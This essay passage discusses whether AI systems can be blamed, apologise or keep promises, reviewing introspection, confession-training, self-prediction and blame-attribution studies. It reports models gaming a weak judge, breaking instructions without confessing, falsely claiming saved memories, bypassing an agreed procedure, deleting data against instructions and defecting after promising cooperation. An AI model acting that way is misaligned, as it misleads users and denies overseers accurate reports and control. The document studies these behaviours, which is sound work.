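*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports experiments that Anthropic ran in 2025 to test whether its Claude models have any access to their own internal activity. Lindsey told a model that he might plant a "thought" in its network, and asked on each trial whether it detected one and what it was about. He planted a concept by steering the model toward it, as Sofroniew and colleagues did with emotions. Under the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials with nothing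 planted, the released models never claimed to detect anything.

Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on blame. He inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's reply, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model answered that the word was an accident. But when he planted the concept of bread in the model's activity before the word appeared, Opus 4.1 often accepted the word as intended. So the model seems to compare what it said with its earlier internal state. People do something similar when they distinguish a slip of the tongue from a remark they meant, and many excuses depend on that distinction. But the model also made up a reason why bread had come to mind, when in fact Lindsey had planted the concept.

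Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the first experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At best, Qwen detected a planted concept in 53.9% of trials, and it named the right concept in at most 13.9%. When it named a wrong concept, that concept was "apple" 74.8% of the time. Planting a concept also led it to make odd claims about itself. At one setting it agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, though it reported planted thoughts more often than that. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes a sceptical interpretation of such results, in which models detect an anomaly but cannot tell whether their internal states or their input changed. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), by contrast, a model's internal activity carried a signal of an earlier injection, but the model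 was still most likely to answer "no" when asked about it.

An agent that knows something happened but has to guess what it was can't do much to explain a wrong. To explain why it deleted a file, for example, it would have to report how much weight it gave to finishing the task and how much to the owner's instruction. Lindsey describes a study by Plunkett and colleagues that comes closer to this. They trained two OpenAI models to make choices by giving randomly chosen weights to different attributes, and the models could then state those weights fairly accurately without seeing their own choices. Further training made their reports more accurate.

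### Training a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) describes a way to train models to report truthfully on what they did. After the model answers a user, a system message can ask it for a confession, in which it lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. This score never affects the reward for the answer, so admitting to cheating does not reduce that reward.

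In OpenAI's example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" without making the counts match, then reported in its confession that it had not complied. OpenAI also trained a model with a deliberately weak judge. The model learned to fool the judge in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, apparently because admitting a trick was easier than inventing a convincing story.

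OpenAI tested a version of GPT-5 Thinking on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This figure appears to include tests in which the model obeyed. If it disobeyed in a fifth of all tests, 4.4% would mean that it failed to confess about 22% of its violations. The figure also leaves out false confessions, which matter as much to anyone trying to learn from an admission. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and thinks most of the missed confessions came from confusion rather than deceit.

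A confession of this kind gives a true account but lacks much of what else uptake involves. The model addresses it to whoever asked for it, who may not be the user it misled, and routinely produces one for any answer on request. The guarantee that the confession won't count against the model also has no place in ordinary blame. A man who admits to his wife that he lied can't require her not to hold it against him, and his admission partly conveys that he accepts she may. But a victim who wants to know what happened may prefer a reliable routine report to a moving apology that gets the facts wrong.

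### People also invent their reasons

None of this would count against models in particular if people were no better. In experiments that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson discussed in 1977, participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, discusses these experiments alongside the evidence on models, which it calls mixed. According to Lederman and Mahowald, people and models both get a real signal that something has happened but invent a story about what it was. If so, Vallor and Vierkant's point that such gaps do not remove responsibility would seem to apply to models too.

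This is a good reply to anyone who demands perfect self-knowledge, but blame usually requires less. A woman who left her friend waiting at the station may not know why she lost track of time, but she knows whether she forgot him or decided that he could wait. Her friend cares which it was because it shows how she regards him. Yue's agent seems to have got this kind of fact wrong.

A person's stated reason also has consequences for her. If she tells her friends that she stayed out of a quarrel because she never interferes, and interferes in another the next week, they will remind her of what she said, and she may revise her principle or her opinion of her motives. Even an invented reason can become true if she goes on to act on it. GPT-5.2 answered the two versions of the dilemma separately, so the principle it gave in the first did not affect its choice in the second.

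### What is left of a promise

A model's reply normally leaves its weights unchanged, so a promise can affect later conduct only if something else carries it forward. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, call a promise empty when neither the agent's tools nor the software that runs the agent could carry it out. If a chatbot runs only when a user writes to it, its offer to remind her tomorrow is empty from the start, rather than broken the next day.

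Researchers sent four small open models 293 requests to do something later. With no tools, the models made an empty promise or claimed to have done something that had not happened in 45.9% of their replies. The rate was 82% for requests to remember something for next time, which are closest to "it won't happen again". Telling the models that they would run only when the user wrote, and would remember nothing, cut the overall rate to 25%. Human checkers thought the automatic judge was too strict, but on the most cautious count the original rate was still at least 31.5%. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed only 4.4% of the time and mostly said plainly that it couldn't do what the user asked, though it was also the automatic judge. Even when the small models had a memory they could write to, in 10.4% of replies they said they had saved something when they hadn't.

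Suppose a bookkeeper asks an AI assistant to tidy a spreadsheet but leave the invoice numbers alone. The assistant deletes them, and when she complains, it writes, "It won't happen again." Who can keep that promise depends on how the assistant's operators have set it up.

| Arrangement | What happens next time | Who can keep the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | The complaint and the promise are still in the context, unless the software has condensed them away | The model, while the conversation lasts |
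| New conversation, no memory | The model has no trace of either | Nobody on the assistant's side, though Ines can repeat her instruction |
| Saved memory | The model works from a note, if it wrote one and the software loads it | The model and the deployer together |
| Standing instructions | Every conversation begins with a rule against deleting such columns | The deployer, so far as the model follows the rule |
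| Restricted tools | The software blocks the deletion until Ines confirms it | The deployer, whatever the model does |
| Retraining | New weights make the deletion less likely for every user | The developer |

Ines wants to know whether the model will keep its promise in the next conversation. Taken literally, the second arrangement guarantees only that the model won't break the promise in the conversation where it made it, because that conversation will never run again. A landlord has the same problem when a departing tenant promises never to smoke in the flat again, since the next tenant might.

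The deployer and the developer have the most power to keep a model's promise, but they did not make it and may not know about it. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), a preprint from a small laboratory, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed ten times out of ten to follow a set procedure and bypassed it every time. When the researchers took away the tools that let models delegate the work, compliance rose from 0% to 75%. The tests were few and the result needs repeating, but it fits what Replit did after the deletion. The company separated development databases from live ones, which protects customers even if the agent's promises are worthless.

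### Knowing one's own weak spots

A sensible promise also depends on predicting one's own behavior. A driver who knows he gets careless late at night can promise to stop driving after ten. That promise is worth more than a general assurance that he will be careful.

Models seem to know little about how they will behave. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how 12 models behaved on nine tests, including how often they abandoned a right answer under pressure, and asked each model to predict its own rates. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions were almost unrelated to what they did, with a correlation of 0.04, where 1 is a perfect match. When they saw the exact test questions, the correlation rose to 0.24. Their predictions for "capable AI agents in general" matched their own behaviour about as well, at 0.28, and other models'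 predictions about themselves matched it better, at 0.35. The one consistent difference was that models predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general.

This is compatible with the more favourable results of Mayne and colleagues, who asked models to explain a decision they had just made rather than to predict how they tend to behave. Together, the two studies suggest that a model's explanation of a particular act is somewhat more reliable than its assurances about how it will act in future.

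Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on records of its own behaviour improved some of its predictions but also changed the behaviour, so its predictions partly described the model as it was before the training. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) is more hopeful, finding that models trained to explain themselves came to track their own changed behaviour better than the fixed descriptions they were trained on.

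### Whose reform retraining is

If many users complained about deleted columns and the developer then trained a version that deleted far fewer, people might say the assistant had learned its lesson. One reason to doubt this is that the developer arranged the whole process, but parents also arrange much of what a child learns, and a girl who stops hitting her brother after enough scolding has still learned not to hit him.

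Scolding a child for hitting can work because she hears it and comes to see hitting differently. In ordinary retraining, the complaint goes to engineers, who decide whether it was fair and what the model should have done, and choose training examples accordingly. The training procedure then adjusts the weights. Because the engineers, rather than the model, considered the complaint, the reform is mostly theirs. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o and restored the previous one, the reform was entirely the company's.

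A developer could give the model a larger part in changing its own conduct. The model might review its conversations, pick out the complaints it judged fair and write what it should have done, and the developer could train it on the results. The model's judgement would then help to cause the change, though the developer would still decide whether to run the process. OpenAI's confession method, by contrast, separates admitting a fault from correcting it. If the trainers penalised an answer whenever the model confessed to a fault in it, the model might learn to stop confessing. The method therefore gets honest admissions by not letting them directly change the conduct they concern. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions "do not prevent bad behavior; they surface it", so engineers still have to correct the behaviour.

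### An agent with lasting memory

If an agent kept a record of its promises, the most obvious obstacle would be gone. Ines could hold it to them, and it could find her complaint and point to what it had done since. She would also have a clearer idea of whom she was addressing, because the conversation in which the agent made a promise and the one in which it next acted would share a history.

But such a memory is still text, which only makes some outputs more likely, as Lemkin's eleven warnings did. Whoever can edit it can delete a promise or add one that the agent never made. Other people may also be able to talk the agent out of its commitments without editing anything. Only the person who received a promise can release the promiser from it. In a simulated workplace chat, *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) found that larger models, and models that reason before answering, dropped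 promises when anyone directly told them they could. Smaller models kept promises even after the right person had released them. The study also found that an agent can get this right by keeping a ledger of what it owes, if it is told the rule about who may release it.

The deployer might also replace the underlying model and keep the notes. The new model would then read a first-person promise written by a different model. Similarly, a new company officer can inherit her predecessor's commitments because everyone treats the company as the party that promised. An agent could inherit promises in the same way if its deployer took responsibility for them, but then the deployer would owe Ines the apology for any broken promise.

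### Evidence of a kept commitment

A promise not to repeat a fault is tested only when the same situation comes up again, so Ines needs to see how the assistant handles many other spreadsheets that contain invoice numbers. If it used to delete the column in 5% of cases and nothing has changed, it still has about a 36% chance of handling 20 spreadsheets without a mistake (0.95²⁰). She would need to see 59 in a row without a mistake before the chance of an unchanged assistant doing that well fell below 5%.

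She should judge from the spreadsheets, not from the assistant's report. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) describes a similar check on a larger scale. The researchers used a market simulator's records to check whether agents kept 525 promises to send money or products within a period set in advance. The agents kept about a third of them, including 56.9% of the promises in emails that the researchers had labelled misaligned and 31.5% of those in neutral emails. A kept promise is therefore weaker evidence of good will towards the other party than a victim might hope.

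Researchers also need to know what would have happened without the promise. *From Apology to Action* (2026) describes language models playing repeated games in which each could cooperate or defect. In one exchange, GPT-5.5 said it wanted to rebuild trust, and both players then cooperated. In another, Claude proposed cooperating and then defected against an opponent that cooperated. These are selected examples, and the players in the first might have cooperated anyway. To find out whether an apology makes a difference, researchers would need to compare games with an apology to otherwise identical games without one.

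They could test Ines's assistant by removing one possible cause of its change at a time. If it went back to deleting columns after they erased its note, the note had been preventing the deletions, and the assistant deserves some credit for writing it. If it stayed careful without the note and with unrestricted tools, the change more likely came from new weights, and the credit goes to the developer. They could also change the task. An assistant that had understood Ines's complaint would leave customer numbers alone too, even though its note mentioned only invoices, and it would still delete a column when she told it to.

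## Whether blaming the machine lets people escape blame

If Ines's AI assistant deletes her invoice numbers again and she spends the afternoon scolding it, she may never write to the company that let it delete columns without asking. Philosophers who would redirect blame to developers and deployers worry about cases like this. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) describes the fear that AI systems will become "responsibility shields", which absorb blame that people deserve and spare them from answering for what they did. Others think that people can blame a machine and its makers at once, as a mother may be angry both with her son for breaking a window and with the older boy who dared him to.

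If people have a limited amount of blame to give for a harm, blaming a machine leaves less for the humans involved, so adding a machine to the parties being rated should lower the humans' ratings. If people judge each party separately, those ratings should stay the same. But the way researchers ask the question can determine the answer. Participants who must divide 100 points among the parties can only blame one more by blaming another less, while participants who rate each party on its own scale can blame everyone heavily.

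### Two early studies

In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), Kneer and Stuart gave 347 people a story about Jarvis, a robot that managed potato fields for a farming company. Jarvis knew of a 20% chance that a new fertiliser would pollute the groundwater and used it anyway. Kneer and Stuart described the robot in three ways. The simplest version had no concept of pollution or human health. The second had both concepts and could form hypotheses about what people think, and the third also had something like emotions. Participants rated how much blame the robot and the company each deserved on a scale from 1 to 7.

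Participants blamed the simplest robot much less than the other two. Kneer and Stuart also concluded that more sophisticated robots drew blame away from the human user, but the evidence for this is weak. The "user" was the farming company, and the robot's sophistication accounted for less than 2% of the variation in how much participants blamed the company. The result also fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055).

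A company that lets a robot with no concept of pollution spread fertiliser is more careless than one whose robot understands the danger. If participants blamed the second company less, a simpler explanation is that it had done less wrong, rather than that the robot had taken over its blame. Their ratings of how wrong the company's decision was changed more clearly than their ratings of blame, which fits this explanation.

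Lima and colleagues ran three studies in which a total of 1,153 participants read about an AI system that rejected a job applicant or gave an emergency patient low priority. Participants rated how much they blamed the system, its developer and its user on separate scales from 0 to 6, and explained their ratings of the system in their own words. Some justified blaming the system, for example by pointing out that it had made the decision. Other things being equal, these participants blamed the system about 1.8 points more than the others did and its developer about 0.3 points more. They blamed the user about as much as the others did.

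The studies may have produced different results because they compare different things. Kneer and Stuart compared groups that read stories with different robots. Lima and colleagues compared people who gave different reasons, so someone who blames freely would tend to blame both the machine and its developer, even if neither judgement affected the other. The human parties also differ. The farming company used the robot, so its counterpart in the later studies is the user, whose ratings didn't change. Developers are easier to connect with a machine, and Lima and colleagues suggest that some participants treated the developer and the machine as one.

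Neither study removed the machine from the list of candidates for blame, so neither shows whether blame moves between parties. The companion experiment in *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) does not show this either, because each participant judged only one agent, which was a human, a company or a robot.

### Mock jurors with and without the machine

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed the machine as a possible target of blame in a preregistered experiment. They asked 199 people in the United States to act as jurors in two of four cases: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and the loss of business data. The jurors first divided 100% of the legal fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI system, and the system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and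 cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

Of the 190 jurors who passed the comprehension checks on both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI system some fault at least once. In the data-loss case, one juror gave it 65% of the fault because it had deleted important data without checking with anyone, and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Defenders of redirection fear this kind of response. Another juror gave the system 35% in the same case, but added that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it.

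Once the system was off the list, its share of the blame had to go to someone else. In the manuscript case, three jurors gave the same first answer and then gave different ones.

| Share of fault (%) | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Juror A, without the AI system | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Juror B, without the AI system | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
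| Juror C, without the AI system | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

Juror A moved the system's whole share of the blame to the deployer. Juror B divided each of the other three shares by 0.85, which kept them in proportion and made them add up to 100 again. Juror C raised the shares of the victim and the user and lowered the deployer's, so for Juror C, blaming the system had not reduced the deployer's share.

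Nguyen and colleagues call a shift of blame toward the victim or the user "blame leakage". With Juror A's answer as the standard, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 answers (73%) that had given the system some fault. With Juror B's answer as the standard, it leaked in only 26 of 95 (27%). The second calculation excludes two answers that had given the system all the fault.

The lower figure is the better guide because the higher one assumes that the deployer should take over the machine's share of the blame, a view that Nguyen and colleagues discuss but do not commit to. They also wrote the kidnapping and weight-loss cases, which account for about a quarter of the 97 answers, so that the deployer did nothing to cause the harm. Jurors who shifted the machine's share to the user in those cases were therefore not excusing a company that was at fault.

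Even the lower figure shows only where people put blame when they have to put it somewhere. Because the shares had to add up to 100, taking the system off the list had to raise someone else's share, whether or not the juror thought any worse of them. Every juror also answered first with the system on the list and then without it, and may have adjusted the first answer instead of thinking again. A second group that never had the system as an option would show whether this order mattered.

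In a third round, Nguyen and colleagues showed the jurors how their percentages would turn into money. Some legal rules have sharp cut-offs, such as a rule that a victim who bears half the fault gets nothing. Few jurors changed their findings to get around such a rule. Among those who learned of one, 10 of 258 answers crossed the cut-off, compared with 3 of 131 among those who had not. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose that careless deployers and users of generative AI should be *jointly and severally liable*, meaning the victim could collect everything owed to her from either. She could then recover from the company even if the jury had put the machine's share on a user who could not pay. Joint and several liability would not help her if the jury had put the machine's share on her.

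### A patient's death and four parties

*In the loop, out of sync*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, describes two experiments on a medical case. An AI system that sorts arriving patients by urgency gives one a low priority, and the patient dies. Participants rated the moral responsibility of the system, the nurse who operated it, the hospital IT staff who designed it, and the board that commissioned it.

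The first experiment had 260 participants and varied the nurse's role. In one version the system needed her approval for each decision, in another she stepped in only when necessary, and in the third she had no control once the system was running. Participants rated the system's responsibility about the same in all three. Their ratings of the nurse hardly differed between the first two versions, but differed from the third by more than 1.39 standard deviations. Ratings of the IT staff and the board also differed between the third version and the others, by more than 0.73 standard deviations.

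The second experiment, with 520 participants, also varied how well the hospital had designed its arrangements. In a good design, the system responded to the reasons that the people involved would think decisive, and at least one person understood the system's abilities and limits. When the design did not meet these conditions, participants held the IT staff and the board somewhat more responsible, with small effects (partial η² of 0.021 and 0.034). Their ratings of the nurse and the system did not change.

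Participants revised their judgements of the people but not of the machine. If they had been dividing a fixed amount of responsibility, such a large change in the nurse's rating should have affected the machine's. But the machine was one of the four candidates in every version, so the experiments don't show how participants would have judged the hospital without it. The results are also preliminary, and the abstract describes the method only briefly.

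### An AI that robs a bank

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, found a similar pattern in five experiments where participants rated each party on a separate 0-to-100 scale. In the basic story, a user tells an AI system to make money quickly, and the system decides on its own to hack bank accounts. Participants gave the system about 74 points of blame and the user about 50. A later experiment added a developer who had skipped proper safety tests. Blame for the user fell to about 36, although in this version he also went shopping and left the system unsupervised, while blame for the system fell only slightly, to about 68. Adding the developer seems to have changed mainly how participants judged the user.

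Another experiment by Carro and Lagnado gives the best support for the fear that machines absorb blame. When they described the same AI system as two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out, blame for the user fell from about 50 to about 28 points, though he had made the same innocent request. When the user had explicitly ordered the hacking, describing the system as two parts made no significant difference, and participants gave him about 90 points either way.

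An extra machine may reduce blame for someone who did little wrong without protecting someone who is plainly guilty. Many companies that deploy AI fall somewhere between these two users, and the experiments don't show whether an extra machine would reduce blame for them. Some of the differences between experiments may also come from who took part, because later experiments were compared with an earlier one that had different participants, who were about eight years younger on average.

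### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a collision to protect the passengers. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person, usually the operator closest to the accident, who takes the blame when an automated system fails and so protects the larger system and the people who run it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to a medical chatbot that recommends a dangerous combination of medicines. The hospital has made a nurse responsible for checking the chatbot's advice, so people blame her for missing the error.

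Elish's examples include Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. She argues that the autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way its certification recognised, so the pilots were the only part of the system that could have failed. Another is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes several failures behind that accident. The software did not recognise the pedestrian, the operator allegedly had too little time to react and no supporting safety culture, and nothing in the car prevented the operator from watching a video. The operator was also inattentive and, unlike Uber, was held criminally liable.

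Experiments also suggest that people hold a human more responsible for a team's mistake when the human's teammate is an AI system. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which about 1,800 participants read about a bank's lending team that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, without being told clearly which member was at fault. Participants assigned the human member 7 to 14 more points of responsibility out of 100 when the other member was an AI system than when it was a person (d = 0.24 to 0.71, where *d* is the difference in standard deviations), even when they had to imagine being the human member. Participants saw the AI system as less autonomous, which helped to explain the effect. The studies were not registered in advance.

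In these studies, a machine absorbed less blame than a human colleague would have. But participants rated only the members of the team, so the ratings don't show how much they would have blamed the bank for choosing the system.

Giving an operator some control can also protect the organisation. In an experiment described in TU Delft's AiTech paper on meaningful human control, published in *AI and Ethics*, participants mainly blamed the drivers of partly automated cars for crashes, even though they recognised that automation had made the drivers less able to prevent them. *The Illusion of Control*, published by the American Council on Science and Health, describes surveys about robotic surgery, X-rays and financial decisions. Participants blamed the manufacturer or hospital more than the operator, but less so if the operator could have overridden the machine. A company could therefore reduce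 its share of blame by adding an override button, even if nobody could press it in time.

An essay on AIhub points out that operators also prevent most failures, and that others then credit the AI system with the resulting reliability. If a nurse catches 99 of the chatbot's errors but misses the hundredth, the chatbot looks safe and the nurse gets blamed for the error that got through.

The crumple zone is a problem for anyone who would redirect blame from a machine to a person simply because the machine cannot reply. The nurse can reply, and can even feel guilty, but like Vallor and Vierkant's airline desk agent, she may have no power to change anything. Defenders of redirection therefore need to say that blame should go to people who were at fault and can change things.

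### What a rating leaves out

All these studies ask people to read a short story and assign blame, fault or responsibility. The participants have not suffered the harm and nobody in the story answers them, so their ratings are closer to what Wang calls private blame than to a complaint addressed to someone. Carro and Lagnado acknowledge that such methods measure what people report rather than how they behave.

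If blame seeks a reply, studies that measure only how people divide blame leave out something important, because a reply can end a complaint without changing anyone's view of who was at fault. Someone who has lost her work might think the company 80% to blame and the chatbot 5%, and still close the window after the chatbot apologises, because an apology was what she wanted. A vignette study would count her as blaming the company, but the company would never hear from her. Some news outlets also treated Grok's apology as xAI's.

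A fluent apology from a program that can't do anything about the problem might instead annoy her enough to make her write to the chief executive. Ratings made before anyone has replied can't show which of these outcomes will happen. Preferences among chatbot apologies can't either, because they don't measure what people still want from the company.

### An experiment with replies

Researchers could test this by wronging people slightly and varying who apologises. Participants might spend twenty minutes on a paid writing task with a chatbot that then deletes the finished text, apparently costing them a bonus. Everyone would learn that the company running the service had let the chatbot delete drafts after a manager dismissed warnings about the risk. At the end, the researchers would explain the deception and pay everyone the bonus.

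Before that, each participant would receive one of five messages, chosen at random:

- a notice that the service had recorded the loss, with no apology
- an apology from the chatbot
- an apology from the company, with no name attached
- an apology from the manager who dismissed the warnings, by name
- an apology from a named support worker who had no part in the decision

The four apologies would use the same words as far as possible, admit the same facts and offer the same remedy, so that only the apologiser differed. Participants would then rate, on separate scales, how much they still wanted an explanation, an apology or a change of practice from each party. The researchers would also record whether participants spent unpaid time writing a complaint, and to whom.

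The most important result would be how much people still demand of those who have not apologised. Suppose, with invented figures, that the average demand on the company is 70 out of 100 after the bare notice, 40 after the company apologises and 55 after the chatbot does. The chatbot's apology would then have lowered the demand on the company by 15 points, half as much as the company's own apology, although the company had said nothing. If the demand stayed at 70 after the chatbot's apology, people would be treating the two parties separately. If it rose to 80, the chatbot's apology would have made things worse for the company. The support worker's apology would test the crumple zone in the same way. If it lowered the demand on the manager, an innocent employee would have met part of the manager's obligation.

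These differences may be small. The smallest that Nyilasy and colleagues found was d = 0.24, and the researchers would need about 270 people in each group, or about 1,350 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. They could also ask some participants what they want from each party both before and after the message, as Nguyen and colleagues did when asking about fault. Other participants should answer only afterwards, in case the first answer influences the second.

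Participants should also rate blame, because they might think the company just as blameworthy after the chatbot's apology but demand less from it. On a communicative theory, the company would then have escaped the part of blame that calls for an answer. Talbert and other protest theorists would look instead at the unpaid complaints, since people who had stopped complaining would no longer be protesting, however much blame they reported.
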